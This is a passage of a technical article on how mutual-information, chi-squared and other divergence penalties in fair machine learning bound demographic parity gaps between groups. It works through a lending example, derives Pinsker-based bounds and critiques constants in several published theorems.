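# Fairness penalties built on mutual information and divergences: when they bound the gaps between groups

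## Group-fairness gaps and dependence penalties

Lenders, employers and universities use machine-learning models to help decide whom to accept, and a model fitted to past records can reproduce old differences between groups in new decisions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how to measure and reduce such differences. Much of their work concerns *group fairness*, which compares outcomes across groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend.

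A common way to reduce gaps between groups is to add a *dependence penalty* to the error that training minimises. The penalty measures how strongly the model's output depends on the protected attribute, and the optimiser trades it off against the error. It is zero exactly when the output and the attribute are statistically independent, which means that every group has the same distribution of outputs. In practice, training usually makes the penalty small but not zero. The gap that can then remain between groups depends on which measure of dependence the developer chose and, quite heavily, on how small the smallest group is.

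Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not work well as a way to close the gap between groups. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes a small experiment by Calders and Verwer on census records. About 30% of the men's records and 11% of the women's were labeled "high income", a difference of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, widened the difference to about 0.34 in its predictions when the data included the sex column. The difference was still 0.28 after the researchers removed that column, because other columns carry information about sex, much as an address can reveal race where neighborhoods are racially segregated.

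### Three gaps between groups

Write S for the group, Y for the true label (would this applicant repay the loan?) and Ŷ for the decision, with 1 as the favourable value. The selection rate of group s is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision, a_s = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s). The *demographic parity gap* is the largest difference in selection rate between any two groups s and s′:

Δ = max |a_s − a_s′|

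To make this gap zero, a lender must approve the same share of applicants from every group, and an employer must hire from every group at the same rate, regardless of how well the candidates are likely to do.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity on two counts. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, so long as the percentages match, and this can come about without ill will where there is little data on one of the groups. And if repayment rates really do differ between groups, parity rules out even the perfect predictor, the one that approves exactly the people who will repay. Their own definitions therefore compare people who have the same true label. The *equal opportunity gap* looks only at people whose true label is positive:

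Δ_EO = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s′)|

The *equalised odds gap*, Δ_odds, is the larger of Δ_EO and the same difference among people with Y = 0. When Δ_EO is zero, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, and candidates who would do the job well have the same chance of an offer. Equalised odds also requires equal chances across groups for people who would not repay and for candidates who would not do the job well.

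A perfect predictor has a gap of zero on both label-based definitions, which is much of their appeal. But both definitions require trusting the labels. Kamishima and colleagues describe a bank that has unfairly refused loans to people who should have had them, so its records contain unfair labels that are hard to detect or correct. A gap computed from such labels is faulty too. The demographic parity gap does not use labels, which is a good reason to keep using it despite the objections.

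### A worked example

Suppose 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. The lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

| | Approved | Refused | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Everyone | 4,800 | 5,200 | 10,000 | 0.48 |

Groups A and B have shares π_A = 0.9 and π_B = 0.1, and selection rates of 0.50 and 0.30. The overall selection rate is q = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48, and the demographic parity gap is Δ = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. Under the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law, the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher. Here it is 60%, so an employer with these figures would fail the test. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) uses this rule as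 a second fairness criterion.

The table does not determine the other two gaps because it has no true labels. If the 4,800 approved applicants are exactly those who would repay, both label-based gaps are zero while Δ stays at 0.20.

Researchers compute the parity gap in different ways, which matters when comparing their results. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the largest difference between any two groups, as above. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, add up the distances between each group's rates and the overall rates, for both approvals and refusals, which gives 0.40 for this table. One measure in Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, is the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall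 rate, which is 0.18 here.

### Adding the penalty to the training loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(θ), an average of the model's prediction errors. Penalised training minimises

L(θ) + λ · D(Ŷ; S)

where D is the dependence measure and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for less dependence. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. For the two label-based gaps the developer computes D within the group of people with Y = 1, or within each label separately.

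Δ is hard to penalise directly because it is computed from counts. A typical classifier computes a score R for each applicant and approves those whose score clears a threshold. Training adjusts the parameters in tiny steps, following the slope of the objective, and a tiny step usually moves no score across the threshold. The counts then stay the same, so the slope of Δ is zero. When one applicant from group B does cross, that group's selection rate jumps by 0.001. Khatti and colleagues point out that this discontinuity keeps the raw gap out of algorithms for continuous optimisation.

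A dependence penalty avoids the problem if it uses the model's probabilities instead of its final decisions. Kamishima and colleagues estimate each group's selection rate by averaging its members' predicted probabilities, so an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of an approval. That average changes smoothly with θ. However, it is the expected selection rate of a lender who approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability, and most lenders apply a cut-off instead. Equal average scores do not imply equal approval rates after the cut-off, a limitation that *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) states explicitly for its own penalty on average scores. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the discrepancy between the smooth stand-in and the fairness definition the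 "surrogate-fairness gap".

A dependence measure also covers every pair of groups with one number. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) splits census records by race, sex and relationship status, each with two values, which makes eight groups and 28 pairs to compare. The measure works just as well for outcomes with more than two values.

Penalties of this kind go back to the *prejudice remover* of Kamishima and colleagues, who added the mutual information between the decision and the protected attribute to the loss of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Lei and colleagues list later penalties built on ordinary correlation, maximal correlation (the highest correlation between any function of the output and any function of the group), and chi-squared dependence.

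### Measuring dependence

The simplest way to compare two probability distributions P and Q is the *total variation distance*:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. For a yes-or-no variable with probabilities p and p′ of "yes", it equals |p − p′| (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023, *Information Theory*). The difference in selection rate between two groups is therefore the total variation distance between their decisions, which is 0.20 in the example. Any upper bound on total variation also bounds this gap.

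The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares distributions through the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under P than under Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence of group B's decisions (30% yes) from the overall decisions (48% yes) is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.48) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.52), or about 0.067 nats. For group A, it is only 0.0008 nats.

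*Mutual information* is the average of these divergences, weighted by group share:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ π_s KL(P(Ŷ | S = s) ‖ P(Ŷ))

For the lender this is 0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.067, or about 0.0074 nats. Polyanskiy and Wu define the same quantity as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the joint distribution of the two variables from the product of their marginals. The product is the distribution that would hold if group made no difference. In the example, 0.1 × 0.48 = 4.8% of all applicants would then be in group B and approved, compared with the actual 3%.

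Once mutual information takes this form, other ways of comparing the two distributions suggest themselves. An *f-divergence* is any quantity of the form

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x) / Q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It looks at how far the ratio P/Q strays from 1, and f sets the charge for each deviation. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, build a training method that accepts any of several such functions as the penalty. The table below applies five of them to the lender, always comparing the joint distribution of decision and group with the product of the marginals.

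| Divergence | f(t) | Value for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (mutual information) | t ln t | 0.0074 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.0144 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.036 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 0.0038 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2) | 0.0038 |

The total variation entry is 0.036 rather than 0.20 because it is the average gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, weighted by group share, while 0.20 is the gap between A and B.

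The chi-squared row is the *chi-squared dependence*, which Lowy and colleagues use as their penalty under the name exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI):

χ²(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(ŷ, s)² / (P(ŷ) P(s)) − 1

For a yes-or-no decision, this simplifies to Σ π_s (a_s − q)² / (q(1 − q)). The numerator is the variance of the selection rates across groups and the denominator is the variance of the decision, so the ratio is the share of the variance in decisions that group membership accounts for. For the lender, the ratio is 0.0036 / 0.2496, or about 1.4%.

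One more tool links a model's inner workings to its decisions. Suppose the model turns each application into a representation Z, a transformed version of the input, and the decision depends on the applicant only through Z. The *data-processing inequality* then gives

I(Ŷ; S) ≤ I(Z; S)

Nothing computed from Z can carry more information about the group than Z itself. Similarly, Polyanskiy and Wu prove that passing two distributions through the same processing step, random or not, never increases any f-divergence between them. If a lender reduces a fine-grained score to five letter grades and then to yes or no, each step can lose information about the group but cannot add any. The inequality holds only if the later steps do not use the group. A lender that sets separate cut-offs for A and B adds information that the score did not contain.

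### Small but not zero

All five measures in the table are zero only at demographic parity, but training with a finite λ usually stops short of it. Near independence, mutual information and chi-squared dependence grow with the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance quarters the penalty. If moving away from independence reduces prediction error in proportion to the distance, the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty at short enough distances, and training settles slightly away from parity. Total variation is an exception because it has a kink at zero, so a large enough λ can hold the model at parity, though the kink also makes optimisation harder. A developer can always raise λ, but this lowers accuracy, and a penalty of zero does not show that a model is useful, since a model that gives every applicant the same answer also achieves it.

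At the end of training, the lender's penalty is only 0.0074 nats, but group B's approval rate is 20 percentage points below group A's. Kamishima and colleagues also offer a version of the penalty that runs from 0 to 1. It divides the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two variables' entropies (a variable's entropy measures its uncertainty), and the lender's value is again small, at 0.016. With other group sizes, the same 0.0074 nats could accompany an even wider gap. The developer therefore needs to know the largest Δ that any table with a given penalty value could have.

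## How mutual information bounds the demographic parity gap

If a lender's decisions and its applicants' group membership share I nats of mutual information, the selection rates of any two groups i and j can differ by at most

|a_i − a_j| ≤ √[(I/2)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)]

where π_i and π_j are the two groups' shares of the applicants. The right-hand side is largest for the two smallest groups, so putting in their shares gives a limit on the demographic parity gap Δ. No selection rate appears on the right, so every table of decisions with the same penalty and the same group shares obeys the same limit.

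### Deriving the bound

For a group with selection rate a and an overall rate q, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the group's decisions from the overall decisions is

kl(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

and the mutual information is I = Σ π_s kl(a_s, q). To get from these logarithms to differences in rates, we need *Pinsker's inequality*, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

kl(a, q) ≥ 2(a − q)²

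For fixed q, the left side minus the right side is zero at a = q, and its slope in a is also zero there. Its second derivative in a is 1/(a(1 − a)) − 4, which is never negative because a(1 − a) is at most 1/4. The difference is therefore convex in a and never falls below zero, which proves the inequality.

Gilardoni's *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszár's f-divergences. Part I* gives the general form, for outcomes with any number of values. The divergence is at least V²/2, where V = Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| is the *L1 distance*. Gilardoni credits Csiszár and Kemperman with independent proofs that built on Pinsker's work. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no decision, V is 2|a − q|, and V²/2 becomes 2(a − q)². Authors often mix up the two distances, and one such mix-up matters later in this section.

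Applying the inequality to every group gives

I ≥ 2 Σ π_s (a_s − q)²

Now suppose a lender wanted a gap of Δ between groups i and j at the lowest possible penalty. Let group i sit x above the overall rate and group j sit y below it, with x + y = Δ. All other groups can sit exactly at the overall rate, where they add nothing to the sum. The lender then has to minimise π_i x² + π_j y². Setting the derivative to zero gives π_i x = π_j y, which means that the smaller group moves further from the overall rate. The minimum is

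π_i π_j Δ² / (π_i + π_j) = Δ² / (1/π_i + 1/π_j)

The condition π_i x = π_j y is also exactly what keeps the overall rate at q, so the lender can choose these rates as long as they stay between 0 and 1. This step is therefore tight, and nearly all the slack in the bound comes from Pinsker's inequality. Substituting the minimum into the previous line gives I ≥ 2Δ²/(1/π_i + 1/π_j), and solving for Δ gives the bound at the top of the section.

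With only two groups, the sum 1/π_A + 1/π_B equals 1/(π_A π_B). If the groups are equal in size, the bound is Δ ≤ √(2I).

### What the bound gives in numbers

The lender with 9,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B had a penalty of 0.0074 nats. A developer who knew only the penalty and the group shares could calculate the bound, which is √(0.0037 × 11.1), or about 0.203. The true gap is 0.20, so the bound is a close estimate in this case.

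The next table shows how the bound on the gap changes with the size of the smaller of two groups when the penalty is fixed at 0.01 nats. It also shows how low the penalty must be to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points.

| Minority share | Bound on the gap at I = 0.01 | Penalty that guarantees a gap of at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.0002 |

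Gaps close to the bound in the last row can occur. If a lender approves 75% of a majority group that makes up 99% of applicants and 9% of the minority group, the penalty is 0.0097 nats and the gap is 0.66. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the penalty reaches 2π_Aπ_B, which is 0.5 nats for equal groups, 0.18 for a 10% minority and 0.02 for a 1% minority.

How much does Pinsker's inequality lose? For two equal groups there is an exact answer. Mutual information is then the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions (the earlier table applied this divergence to a different pair). *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the smallest value this divergence can take at each total variation distance. In the notation used here, it is

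I ≥ ln 2 − h((1 + Δ)/2)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. A lender reaches this minimum by placing the two selection rates symmetrically around one half. With rates of 75% and 25%, for instance, the mutual information is 0.131 nats and √(2I) is 0.511, against a true gap of 0.50. For small penalties the difference is negligible.

The bound is looser when the lender approves very few people, or nearly everyone. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) includes a refinement by Ordentlich and Weinberger that replaces the 2 in Pinsker's inequality with

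φ(q) = ln((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q)

This factor is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 2, and grows as q approaches 0 or 1. For a university that admits 5% of its applicants, φ = 3.27, which lowers the bound on its gap by about a fifth. For the lender, with q = 0.48, the bound barely changes. The refinement requires no extra information, because the developer already knows the overall rate.

### From decisions to representations

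So far the penalty has measured one set of decisions. Many developers instead penalise a representation Z, a transformed version of the input, because others will build classifiers from it. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) consider a data owner who releases representations to vendors without knowing what the vendors will predict. The owner sets a limit, I(Z; S) < ε, and training maximises the expressiveness of the representation within that limit. The argument for the limit is intuitive. If Z carries no information about the group, no vendor can guess the group from it better than chance, but if Z carries a lot, a vendor could guess the group and decide unfairly. Song and colleagues describe their constraints as interpretable by non-expert users, but they do not convert ε into a gap between groups, and a non-expert would probably struggle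 to interpret a limit of 0.05 nats.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, supplied a conversion. Their theorem, which they use to justify a new training method, covers every decision procedure that sees only Z. For two groups, with π the share of one of them,

I(Z; S) ≥ g(π, Δ)

where g is a convex function that is zero at Δ = 0 and strictly increasing. Because g only ever rises, a cap on the information is also a cap on Δ. This holds for a vendor who has never heard of fairness, and equally for one who is trying to discriminate.

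Earlier work had usually justified the same penalty by the data-processing inequality, I(Ŷ; S) ≤ I(Z; S). Gupta and colleagues object that "this fact alone implies nothing about statistical parity". They are right, since both sides of the inequality are in nats and neither is a difference in selection rates. The missing step is short, though. The bound derived above applies to any decision Ŷ, so a developer can put the two inequalities together:

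Δ ≤ √[(I(Ŷ; S)/2)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)] ≤ √[(I(Z; S)/2)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)]

The first inequality is Pinsker's, and the second is the data processing inequality. Together they give a guarantee for every classifier built on Z, with any number of groups.

### The proof by Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues use the distribution of the representation Z instead of the information in the decisions. Here, p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of Z in groups 0 and 1, p is its overall distribution, and w(z) is the probability that the classifier approves someone with representation z.

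They start by bounding the gap by a distance between the groups' representations. A group's selection rate is the average of w(z) over its members, so

Δ = |∫ w(z) (p₁(z) − p₀(z)) dz|

Moving the absolute value inside the integral and replacing w(z) by 1, its largest possible value, gives Δ ≤ V, where V = ∫ |p₁(z) − p₀(z)| dz is the L1 distance between the two groups' densities.

Next they write the mutual information as a *weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is the same average of divergences as before, now for Z:

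I(Z; S) = (1 − π) KL(p₀‖p) + π KL(p₁‖p)

Here π is the share of group 1. Since p is a mixture of p₀ and p₁, the L1 distance from p is πV for p₀ and (1 − π)V for p₁. As in the lender's case, the smaller group's distribution is further from the overall distribution.

To turn divergences into distances they use an inequality by Toussaint, which sharpens Pinsker's. A divergence between two distributions at L1 distance V is at least

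f(V) = max{ ln((2 + V)/(2 − V)) − 2V/(2 + V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }

The leading term, V²/2, comes from Pinsker's inequality, and the others matter only at large distances. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) prints the last term as V⁸/288. The version with V⁶ is still valid, because Topsøe's polynomial bound, which Gilardoni reproduces, has the same first two terms and a larger third term, V⁶/270.

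Since f is increasing and Δ ≤ V, the pieces combine into

I(Z; S) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ)

and the right-hand side is the function g.

### A factor of two

This bound is looser than it needs to be, since V can be as large as 2 and Δ cannot exceed 1. The slack comes from moving the absolute value inside the integral. Because p₀ and p₁ each integrate to 1, the regions where p₁ is larger and the regions where p₀ is larger each contribute half of V. A classifier that approves everyone in the regions where p₁ is larger, and nobody elsewhere, has a gap of V/2. No classifier can have a larger gap, because approving people in the remaining regions narrows it. The bound therefore tightens to Δ ≤ V/2, where V/2 is the total variation distance.

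The tighter limit already appears in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), in a proof that treats a classifier's decisions as guesses about the group. No classifier can do better than the best possible guesser, whose success equals the total variation distance (called the statistical distance in that paper). *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes this guesser, which picks the group under which each z is more likely. A lender that approved people by this rule would produce a gap of exactly V/2, so the limit cannot be improved further.

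To leading order, the printed theorem gives Δ ≤ √(2I/(π(1 − π))), twice the bound derived earlier. For the lender, this bound is 0.41 instead of 0.203, and including the higher-order terms lowers it only to 0.405. Replacing Δ with 2Δ inside f fully corrects the theorem.

The printed version is even weaker with more than two groups. Gupta and colleagues derive I ≥ f(αΔ), where α is the share of the smallest group. They average the distances over groups before squaring them, which squares α as well. Squaring before averaging would leave α to the first power. For three groups with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% and a penalty of 0.01 nats, the printed version allows a gap of 1.41, which is no limit because the gap cannot exceed 1. Correcting the factor of two lowers this to 0.71, and the bound from the start of this section gives 0.32.

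The factor has mattered in practice. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to base a guarantee on the theorem as printed. They tested it on Adult, a standard census data set in which one group makes up about 66.8% of the records. To keep the gap below 0.2, they had to hold the mutual information below 0.0044 nats. With half the L1 distance, the limit would have been 0.018 nats, four times as high. Under the stricter limit, the measured gaps stayed close to zero but the predictions got worse, and they judged the approach impractical. They instead trained an adversary to find the worst gap, which requires assuming that the adversary is close to optimal.

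That might not have made the approach work. The quantity they kept below the limit was an upper bound on I(Z; S) that also counts what Z reveals about individuals beyond their group, so it can be far larger than I(Z; S). Still, part of the apparent weakness of mutual information came from an error in one line of a proof. Luo and colleagues also set total variation aside because they knew of no function that relates it to the parity gap, but it equals the largest parity gap that any classifier on the representation can have.

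### Does a small gap mean little information?

For a fixed yes-or-no decision it does. Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues (2018), in *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures*, prove a result that amounts to

I ≤ T · H(S)

where H(S) is the entropy of group membership and T is the largest total variation distance between any one group and the mixture of all the others. For decisions, this distance compares one group's selection rate with an average of the other groups' rates, so it cannot exceed Δ. It follows that I ≤ Δ · H(S), and a developer who drives the gap to zero drives the penalty to zero as well.

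For two equal groups, *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) has both directions in a single line. In terms of the gap, it is

Δ²/2 ≤ I ≤ Δ ln 2

A gap of 0.20 can therefore correspond to a mutual information penalty of anywhere from 0.02 to 0.14 nats. Selection rates of 60% and 40% give 0.020 nats, at the bottom of the range, while rates of 20% and zero give 0.075 nats. For the same gap, the penalty is larger when one group is never selected, which a developer may well want.

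A representation Z can carry a lot of information about group even when a classifier that uses it has no gap, because the classifier may ignore most of what Z contains. Suppose Z consists of an applicant's repayment history, which is independent of group in this population, and a postcode that reveals the group exactly. A vendor that uses only repayment history has a gap of zero. But Z contains all the information about group, which is 0.325 nats when the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, and a second vendor could use the postcode to approve everyone in group A and nobody else. An audit of the first vendor's decisions would not reveal this problem with the representation.

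Luo and colleagues seem to overlook this when they argue that the theorem is too conservative. They take a point from a plot by Gupta and colleagues, also for Adult, where the information is about 0.035 nats and the gap about 0.15. The printed theorem requires 0.0025 nats to guarantee that gap, but they write that 0.035 is enough "in reality". However, 0.15 is a measured gap, and the guarantee they want must also cover classifiers that have not been trained yet. At 0.035 nats the corrected bound allows a gap of up to 0.28, which a measurement of 0.15 does not rule out.

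The result carries over to representations if it is stated for all classifiers at once. If no classifier on Z can produce a gap above T, then the total variation distance between any two groups is at most T, and Melbourne and colleagues' result gives I(Z; S) ≤ T · H(S). This bound can hold with equality. For example, a representation might reveal the group of one person in twenty, chosen at random, and be blank for everyone else. With two equal groups, the worst possible gap is 0.05, and the information is 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035 nats. A developer who knew only the information would calculate a bound of √(2I) = 0.26, about five times the true worst case. So even the corrected bound can greatly overstate the gap for a representation that reveals a lot about a few people. A bound based on the information alone can't be much smaller, because other representations with the same 0.035 nats allow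 a gap of about 0.26.

### Limits in nats under the name of parity

Some researchers now define approximate parity as a cap on information. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, say that a representation has "bounded statistical parity" if its mutual information with the protected attribute is at most ε. They relax exact independence because, for some data, a representation that is independent of the group cannot contain any information about the individual either, which makes it useless.

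Their numerical examples use ε = 0.1. If ε is in nats, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.45 between two equal groups. One example has groups with shares of 10%, 10% and 80%. The bound is then 0.75 between a small group and the large one, and exactly 1 between the two small groups, which is no restriction. If the logarithms are to base 2, ε is 0.069 nats and the bound between the two small groups falls to 0.83.

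A decision rule can come close to that limit. Suppose a lender approves 95% of one small group, 5% of the other and half of everyone else. The mutual information is 0.099 nats, so with ε in nats the lender satisfies "bounded statistical parity" despite a gap of 0.90. A small enough ε does guarantee a small gap, but for these three groups, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 would require an ε of 0.001 nats, a hundredth of the value in the example.

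Whether a cap on mutual information limits the parity gap also depends on which two variables the information is measured between. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) uses "bounded demographic parity" to mean a cap on the information between the trained model and the list of group labels in its training sample. That cap limits how much someone could learn about those labels by inspecting the model, but it does not limit the gap in the model's decisions. If a lender chose the rule "approve group A, refuse group B" before collecting any data, the rule would contain no information about the training sample, and the gap would be 1. The paper therefore proves separate theorems for the parity gap.

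## Chi-squared penalties, maximal correlation and other divergences

With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the chi-squared dependence fixes the demographic parity gap exactly once the developer knows the overall selection rate q and the share π of one of the groups:

χ² = π(1 − π)Δ² / [q(1 − q)]

For yes-or-no decisions, the chi-squared dependence is Σ π_s (a_s − q)² / (q(1 − q)), where q is the overall selection rate. If group B has share π and the groups' selection rates differ by Δ, group B's rate lies (1 − π)Δ from q and group A's lies πΔ from q on the other side. The numerator is then π(1 − π)²Δ² + (1 − π)π²Δ² = π(1 − π)Δ². The lender's penalty of 0.0144 gives Δ = √(0.0144 × 0.2496 / 0.09) = 0.20, which is the true gap.

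Mutual information also nearly determines the gap. With two groups and known q and π, at most two gaps are consistent with a given mutual information, one for each direction of the disparity. No simple formula gives these gaps, so the developer has to search for them numerically. The chi-squared identity needs only a square root, and it gives the same gap size whichever group does better.

The overall approval rate matters a lot here. In the next table, only that rate changes, while the penalty stays at the lender's 0.0144 and the minority at 10% of applicants.

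| Overall selection rate | Gap |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.087 |
| 1% | 0.040 |

So a given chi-squared value permits a narrower gap when the favourable decision is rare, but that narrower gap can be larger in relative terms. At an overall rate of 5%, a gap of 0.087 means selection rates of about 12.8% and 4.1%. The lower rate is about a third of the higher, which is much worse under the four-fifths rule than the lender's 60%.

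Because the penalty depends on q, it can also fall while the gap stays the same. Take two equal groups with selection rates of 20% and zero, for which χ² is 0.11. If training raises both rates by 40 percentage points, to 60% and 40%, χ² drops to 0.04 but the gap is still 20 percentage points. Prediction error would usually stop training from going that far, but a developer who compares penalties between two models should also compare their overall selection rates.

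### More than two groups or outcomes

With many groups, the argument from the previous section applies again. A gap of Δ between groups i and j requires Σ π_s (a_s − q)² to be at least Δ² / (1/π_i + 1/π_j), whatever the other groups do. Dividing by q(1 − q) and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ √[χ² q(1 − q)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)]

This step does not use Pinsker's inequality, so it avoids the slack that inequality introduces when decisions are rare. If the developer does not know q, the bound still holds with q(1 − q) replaced by its maximum, ¼.

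With three groups, χ² no longer determines the gap exactly. Suppose the groups have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the lender approves half of the large group and 30% of each small one. The gap is 0.20 and χ² is 0.026. With the same shares and overall approval rate, the same χ² is also compatible with a gap of 0.36 between the two small groups. The developer therefore can't tell from the penalty alone which rates differ.

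The bound extends to decisions with more than two values. A bank might approve, refuse or refer an application. Merging "refuse" and "refer" into "not approved" cannot increase the χ², because processing never increases an f-divergence. The bound therefore holds for the approval rate with the χ² of the three-way decision, and likewise for the refusal and referral rates. For a representation Z, every yes-or-no decision a vendor bases on Z satisfies the bound with χ²(Z; S) in place of χ²(Ŷ; S) and ¼ in place of q(1 − q).

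The bound also holds after merging values of the protected attribute. For example, a penalty computed on exact ages in years also bounds the gap between people under 30 and people over 60. If each of these groups contains a fifth of the applicants, 1/π_i + 1/π_j is 10. No such bound is possible for single ages if age is continuous, because each age then has a share of zero.

### Three bounds for the ERMI penalty

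Lowy and colleagues justify using chi-squared dependence (exponential Rényi mutual information, or ERMI) partly by showing that it is an upper bound on other measures of unfairness. They claim little originality for these results, and prove those for which they know of no published proof. The lender example is a convenient test because every quantity in the lemmas is easy to compute for a two-by-two table.

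Lemma 1 covers mutual information and also explains the penalty's odd name. Let t be the ratio of the actual probability of a decision-group pair to the probability it would have under independence. Mutual information is the average of ln t. The *Rényi mutual information of order 2* is the logarithm of the average of t, which equals ln(1 + χ²), so taking its exponential and subtracting 1 gives χ². Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Therefore

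I ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

For the lender, the inequalities are 0.0074 ≤ 0.0143 ≤ 0.0144. The first becomes an equality if the lender approves everyone in one of two groups of equal size and nobody in the other, because I and ln(1 + χ²) are then both ln 2.

A developer could put this into the Pinsker bound to get a guarantee on the gap, but the guarantee is looser than the one from the direct formula. For the lender, the Pinsker bound gives 0.28 and the direct formula gives 0.20.

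Lemma 3 concerns differences in joint probability. The lender's share of approved applicants from group B, for example, is 0.018 below its value under independence. Lowy and colleagues define the *L_q violation* by raising the absolute differences in all cells to the power q, adding them up and taking the q-th root (this q is an exponent, not the selection rate). For q = 1 it is the plain sum, and as q grows it approaches the largest single difference. They prove that

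L_q ≤ √χ²

The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality once to the sum of the differences, and the other cases follow because L_q never exceeds L₁. The lender's four cells are all off by 0.018, so L₁ is 0.072 and the largest difference is 0.018, both well below √χ² = 0.120. The lemma is correct, but it does not bound the gap in selection rates, because the differences on its left-hand side are multiplied by each group's share.

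Lemma 8 gets closer to that gap. It bounds the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate, for any outcome:

max |P(ŷ | s) − P(ŷ)| ≤ √χ² / π_min

where π_min is the share of the smallest group. A companion lemma has the same form for equal opportunity. For the lender the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.120 / 0.1 = 1.20. Two selection rates can't differ by more than 1, so the lemma is true and does not constrain this lender at all.

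The sharp version, for a yes-or-no decision, is

|a_s − q| ≤ √[χ² q(1 − q)(1 − π_s) / π_s]

which gives √(0.0036 × 9) = 0.18, exactly the true distance. To derive it, fix one group's distance from the overall rate and let all the other groups share the opposite deviation equally, which is the cheapest way to keep the overall rate at q.

Chi-squared dependence divides each squared difference by P(ŷ)P(s). Lemma 8 is loose mainly because Lowy and colleagues replace these denominators with 1, then divide by π_min² to turn joint probabilities back into rates. Keeping P(s) would have left a single factor of π_min. In the lender example, the extra π_min loosens the bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and dropping P(ŷ) loosens it by another factor of about 2. With a 10% minority, Lemma 8 is informative only when the penalty is below 0.01, while the sharp version is informative below about 0.44.

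Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that their first three lemmas are not tight, but write that "this is not of practical concern", since any model with a small enough ERMI will also have small fairness violations by the other measures. This is a reasonable defence of minimising the penalty, but a weaker one if the developer wants to stop training at some value and state a limit on the gap, because the constants in the lemmas then determine whether that value gives a meaningful limit.

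### Maximal correlation

The ordinary correlation coefficient can be zero for two variables that depend strongly on each other. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0, while half of group B has a score of 1 and the other half has a score of −1. The average score is the same in both groups, so the correlation between score and group is zero. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

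Rényi's *On measures of dependence* (1959) lists properties that a good measure of dependence should have and checks the usual candidates against them, and ordinary correlation fails several. *Maximal correlation* avoids the problem by taking the maximum over all functions f of the output and g of the group:

ρ(R; S) = max corr(f(R), g(S))

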